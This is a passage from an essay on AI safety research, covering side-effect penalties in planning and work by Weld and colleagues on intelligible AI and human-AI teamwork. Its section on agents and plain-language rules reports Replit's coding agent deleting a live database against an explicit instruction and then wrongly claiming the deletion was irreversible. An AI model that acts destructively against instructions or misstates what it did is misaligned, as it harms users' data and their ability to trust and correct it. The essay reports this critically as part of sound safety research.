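Under dont-disturb, an agent would take a detour of any length to avoid breaking the vase. Relative reachability allows the kind of trade-off that Weld and Etzioni had given up, but someone has to choose λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty, and a poor choice can leave the vase unprotected.

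For files, the measure comes close to the 1994 tape constraint without anyone having to write that constraint. Deleting a file that is also on tape incurs little penalty, because the agent can copy it back, while deleting the only copy incurs a larger one, because it makes many states unreachable. But the measure treats a thesis and a worthless scratch file alike unless someone adds weights. It is also more lenient than restore. A construction robot that leaves its steamroller on the highway incurs little or no penalty, because it could still drive the steamroller away, whereas restore would require it to do so.

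Krakovna and her three co-authors on the technical paper on relative reachability had all worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which cites the 1994 paper in its criticism of hand-written constraints.

Other researchers kept a strict ranking instead of using a single score. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a method that ranks completing the task above avoiding side effects. The designer sets a "slack", the amount of task performance that the agent may give up to reduce side effects. Weld and Etzioni's restore also ranks below the user's goal, but it has no slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is unsuitable where side effects threaten safety. Weld and Etzioni would have used dont-disturb in those cases.

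Under the 1994 scheme, an agent may change anything that no constraint protects. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) reversed this default, allowing the agent to change only what the user has explicitly permitted. The agent chooses its questions to the user so as to limit the worst possible loss from not knowing the answers. This resembles Weld's proposal to ask before acting, but here the agent asks because it lacks permission, so even a familiar command such as deleting a file would prompt a question.

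### The return to classical planning

In 2022 Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues took up the problem in the kind of planning where Weld and Etzioni had first posed it. Their paper, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, defines a side effect as any change a plan causes that the goal did not prescribe. They describe incomplete goals as an apparently "overlooked topic" in classical planning. Their reference list omits the 1994 paper, and they credit research on MDPs, including relative reachability, as their inspiration. Their work closely resembles Weld and Etzioni's, but there is no sign that one led to the other.

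Their simplest method finds the plan that changes the fewest facts. After the planner reaches the goal, it must check off every fact that the goal does not mention. Each changed fact adds 1 to the plan's total and unchanged facts add nothing, so the plan with the lowest total has the fewest side effects. This works like a restore constraint on everything, except that the planner minimizes violations across the whole plan. It can therefore find tidy plans that the two-phase method of 1994 could miss, but it needs the more computationally demanding search that Weld and Etzioni had rejected.

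A second method is to check what other agents can still do afterwards. In one test, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals can't cross the oil. The truck can clean at most three patches. An ordinary planner found a route in half a second, but the route changed 17 facts and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. Minimizing the number of changed facts took about 20 seconds and reduced it to 13, but still blocked all three goals. Planning to preserve the animals' goals took 38 seconds and blocked only one.

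So a tidier world is not always less harmful, at least in this small example. But preserving goals requires someone to list the goals that others might have, and it scales poorly. In a warehouse problem, adding irrelevant duplicates to triple the number of objects raised the time needed just to set up the search from about 1 second to almost 50.

### Agents and rules in ordinary language

Etzioni and Weld used a deleted paper to illustrate a danger that has since become real. In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent's claim that it could not undo the deletion was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data.

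Lemkin's instruction was in effect a dont-disturb constraint in plain English, but nothing checked the agent's commands against it before they ran. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones. This protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction, and it fits Weld's 2017 view that safety depends heavily on what a system has the power to do.

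Researchers are also writing rules for robots in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tests these "constitutions", including Asimov's three laws and a later version that puts humanity above any individual. A language model uses the rules to assess whether an action is acceptable. It can apply "do not injure a human being" to situations that nobody has described in logic, which the 1994 planner could not do. But this method does not prove that the robot will obey. The best constitution, which a model generated from examples, matched human judgments in 84.3 percent of cases and did better than the rules people wrote.

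## Understandable AI and human–AI teams, 2016 to 2026

The 1994 planner could test a plan for harm because a person had written down the effects of every action. A machine learning system has no such list. It learns its own rules from examples, and the people who rely on it may not know those rules. From about 2016, Weld worked less on constraints inside the agent and more on helping people understand an AI system and check its answers. In 2018, he and Gagan Bansal, a doctoral student at Washington, released two papers, one on finding a system's hidden errors and one on making its behavior understandable. They acknowledged the Future of Life Institute's grant in both.

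### Unknown unknowns

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In the Future of Life Institute's *Explainable AI* (2017), Weld describes one that has learned to recognize dogs from photographs of brown and black dogs. When it first receives a picture of a white dog, it may report with great confidence that the animal is not a dog.

Classifiers usually give a confidence score with each answer. A low score marks a "known unknown", which the program can pass to a person. The error on the white dog is an "unknown unknown", a wrong answer with a high score. Such errors are a problem for Weld's proposal that agents ask a person about unusual cases, because a high score doesn't mark the case as unusual.

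Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, consider someone who uses a classifier over the web and can't see its training data. The user can pay a person to check a limited number of its confident answers, and has to choose which ones. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, had published the first algorithm for making this choice. It groups similar inputs and focuses on groups where earlier checks found errors. But it gives every error the same credit, so it tends to find the same mistake repeatedly. In one test, most of the first five errors it found were photos of similar tabby cats near a cage.

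Bansal and Weld instead score a set of checks by how much of the test data the discovered errors resemble:

U = Σ *c*(*x*) · max sim(*x*, *q*)

The sum runs over every input *x* that the classifier has confidently placed in the category of interest, and *c*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence. For each *x*, *q* is the most similar discovered error, and sim(*x*, *q*) measures their similarity from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier labels ten near-identical tabbies and ten near-identical black cats as dogs, each with confidence 0.9. If similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them, discovering the first tabby adds 10 × 0.9 = 9 to the sum. A second tabby adds nothing, but the first black cat adds another 9.

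To test the method, Bansal and Weld removed all black cats from the training photos of a cat-and-dog classifier and created gaps in the training data of three text classifiers. Their search scored 24 to 46 percent higher than the 2017 algorithm. On average, it reached 60.9 percent of the score of a search given the location of every error in advance. The comparison with the 2017 algorithm somewhat favors the new method, because the earlier one was not designed to maximize this score. Both methods need a person who can recognize the right answer, which is easy for cat photos but much harder for medical diagnoses.

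### What makes AI intelligible

Once people have found such an error, Weld expected them to ask why the system made it and why it was so confident. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in the input will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. This is less demanding than predicting the output itself. Suppose a program judges whether a review is positive by adding up weights for thousands of words. A person can't do that sum in their head, but they can look up the weight of "terrible" and see how removing the word would change the total.

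They apply the same standard to planners. A planner's proof that its plan will work depends on its descriptions of actions and goals, which are usually approximate, and "one can't trust a proof that is based on (possibly) incorrect premises." The 1994 safety check had this weakness too.

One way to make AI intelligible is to use a model simple enough to inspect. Weld and Bansal's main example is a type of model called a GA²M:

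*y* = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The prediction *y* is a starting value β₀, plus a contribution from each feature and each pair of features. A person can view each contribution as a graph. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and its graphs showed that a history of asthma *lowered* the risk, probably because patients with asthma had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on test data, but it would have dangerously underestimated the risk to an asthma patient without that treatment. Because the mistake was visible, a doctor could set the asthma term to zero, or the developers could add the missing treatment information.

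This approach works with a moderate number of meaningful features. For images and text, which can involve millions of features, Weld and Bansal found that simple models performed much worse than neural networks. The alternative is to keep the complex model and explain it with a simpler one. The LIME system does this for one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the complex model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model may match the complex one well only near that input.

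Any such simplification leaves something out, and the user can't tell whether the missing part matters. Weld and Bansal proposed letting the user keep asking questions. In their example, a classifier correctly identifies a fish, but the explanation highlights the sea anemones behind it. The user asks which training photos influenced the answer and sees clownfish among anemones. The user then erases the background and runs the classifier again to find out whether it is recognizing the fish or the background. Weld and Bansal were sketching a future system and did not test whether it would help people reach better conclusions. They also noted that psychologists have found people consider a claim more likely to be true simply because someone has explained it.

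### Mental models and compatible updates

Even without explanations, people who work with an AI system gradually form a mental model of when it is right and when it errs. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with an online game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judges whether an object is defective, and the player can accept its recommendation or press a "compute" button that always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The true labels are random, so players can learn when to trust Marvin but not how to spot defects themselves.

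The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. Teams scored higher when Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as "wrong on red squares", than when they followed a rule with two parts, such as "wrong on red squares and on small circles". Teams also scored higher when the errors followed the rule consistently. One player, whose Marvin was wrong on all small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and worked out the full rule only after about 45 rounds. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, but this may also have removed honest players who never worked out the rule.

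*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* found a similar pattern in another game, where players who won more often had better estimates of the AI's abilities. This is a correlation, so they may have learned about the AI by playing well, rather than played well because they understood it.

A user's mental model of an AI system can mislead them when the system changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a short version of their paper "Updates in Human-AI Teams", gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to the hospital. The AI is 95 percent accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98 percent but introduces errors on elderly patients that the doctor doesn't know about.

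They measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Suppose the old model is right on 80 cases out of 100, and the new one is right on 72 of those 80. The score is 72/80, or 0.90. If the new model also solves 15 of the 20 cases that the old one got wrong, accuracy rises from 80 to 87 percent. But the new model makes 8 errors in cases where users had good reason to trust it.

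The researchers tested the effect in the Marvin game. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 percent. Teams improved when the update only removed errors, for example when Marvin had been wrong on all blue squares and was now wrong only on the small ones. When the update introduced new kinds of error, teams did worse than those that received no update, because players had to learn the new pattern.

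Ordinary training does little to prevent this. In one simulation, the researchers trained a model on 200 examples to predict deaths in the hospital, then trained a replacement on 5,000. The replacement was better overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. To remedy this, they added a penalty during training for errors on examples the old model got right. Developers could often gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, although high compatibility could require a much larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) later adapted the penalty to individual users.

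The problem also applies to current language models, because companies replace them often and people form habits around each version. But a language model's pattern of errors is much harder for users to learn than the game's single fixed rule, because the model handles thousands of kinds of tasks.

### When to accept advice

When a user can either accept an AI's answer or solve the case alone, the better choice depends on the AI's confidence, the user's skill, the effort required, and the penalty for a mistake. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model this choice with the following payoffs, where β is the penalty for a mistake and λ is the deduction for the effort of solving the case.

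| Choice | Final answer is right | Final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, as given by its confidence score, and *a* the probability that the user would be right alone. Accepting has an average payoff of *p* − (1 − *p*)β. Solving has an average payoff of *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

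*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, a user who is always right should accept advice when the AI's confidence is at least 0.75. If the user is right only 80 percent of the time, the threshold drops to 0.55. If the user is always right but the penalty for mistakes, β, is 5, the threshold rises to about 0.92.

With such a user, the AI's accuracy matters only when its confidence is above the threshold. A developer could therefore sacrifice accuracy on uncertain cases, which the user will solve anyway, to improve it on confident ones. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximize the team's expected payoff and compared them with models trained in the usual way.

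The results support the mathematical point better than the practical one. For predicting hospital deaths, the simpler model the researchers tested was 0.4 percentage points less accurate, but the team's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760. That payoff was calculated using the model's stated confidence. When the researchers counted right and wrong answers instead, the payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and it fell on all four real-world datasets. The study also had no human participants. It assumed a perfectly rational user who fully trusts the confidence score, and such a user would accept every unknown unknown above the threshold.

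### Explanations and complementary performance

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's errors. Earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but in those experiments the AI was usually much better at the task than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1 percent of the time alone and 74.6 percent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time, so it would have been best to let the AI decide by itself.

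In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues looked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The tasks were to judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or to answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the most influential words or a phrase that an expert had chosen, and for the logic questions, it was a short written argument. About 100 people completed each version.

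Teams of people and AI did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not add to the gain. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. Accuracy rose to 89 percent when people saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and was 88 percent when they also saw its explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. They improved decisions when the AI was right and generally worsened them when it was wrong, so the effects nearly canceled out. For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious to most people. The researchers also presented arguments for the AI's two leading answers when it was unsure. This made people less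 likely to follow doubtful advice, but didn't significantly improve their final decisions.

The study is strong evidence against assuming explanations are a safeguard, because it measured people's actual decisions and gave them a bonus for beating the AI. It is weaker evidence about doctors or judges, who know their subjects and may examine an explanation more critically than online workers do.

### Verifiability

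Raymond Fok, another Washington researcher, and Weld proposed a reason for these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. An accurate account of how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

Their clearest example is a maze in which an AI reports that a path to the exit exists and draws it. Finding a path can take a long time, but following the drawn line takes seconds. The user can accept the answers that check out and spend effort only on the rest. Highlighted words in a film review don't allow such a quick check. They may contain real praise in a review that is negative overall, so the user has to read all of it. A highlighted sentence can settle a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, if it comes from a trusted source.

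Easy checking can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that names the right object in a picture only 10 percent of the time, but whose correct answers are easy to confirm. A person who, working alone, is right 80 percent of the time would accept those answers and judge the other 90 percent of cases themselves, for a total accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let the person check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, it did not. In the remaining three, the team outperformed both, but it had also done so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and the tasks differed in many other ways. Predicting new results would be a better test. They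 suggest one in which an AI recommends the nearest of three exits from a maze. They expect that showing the path to that exit won't help much, but showing the shortest path to each of the three will.

Explanations can also help without proving an answer right. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help in this way but consider it rare, because an AI's reasons can be plausible even when its answer is wrong, and a correct answer can also rest on bad reasons.

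A more serious problem is that people may not bother to check the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), ran five maze studies with 731 participants. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze, and so did paying people more for correct answers. Fok and Weld count this as support for their theory, but it also means that an explanation's value depends on what the user stands to gain from checking, as well as on what the explanation contains.

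In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams did worse on decisions than on creating content. Adding explanations made no significant difference on average, which fits Fok and Weld's view if most of those explanations gave people no way to check the AI's answer.

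### Language models and Asta

The AI in the LSAT experiment got 65 percent of its questions right. The researchers found no program that could write reasonable explanations for its answers, so they wrote the explanations by hand. Today's language models are far more accurate on such questions and can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. The experiment's accuracy figures are out of date, but its finding that explanations can make people accept wrong answers has become more relevant.

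Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with language model answers in an experiment with 308 participants, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Explanations again made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Fok and Weld's theory would predict the result for sources, since readers can check an answer against its source.

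Ai2's research assistant Asta takes this approach by attaching citations to the claims in its summaries of scientific literature, so that researchers can check the papers behind them. This is similar to the Einstein example, but a scientific claim is often harder to confirm than a birthplace. A researcher may need to read a paper's methods to know whether it supports the summary, and the paper itself may be wrong. Citations also can't reveal a relevant study that Asta missed, so the researcher still has to know the field or search it independently.
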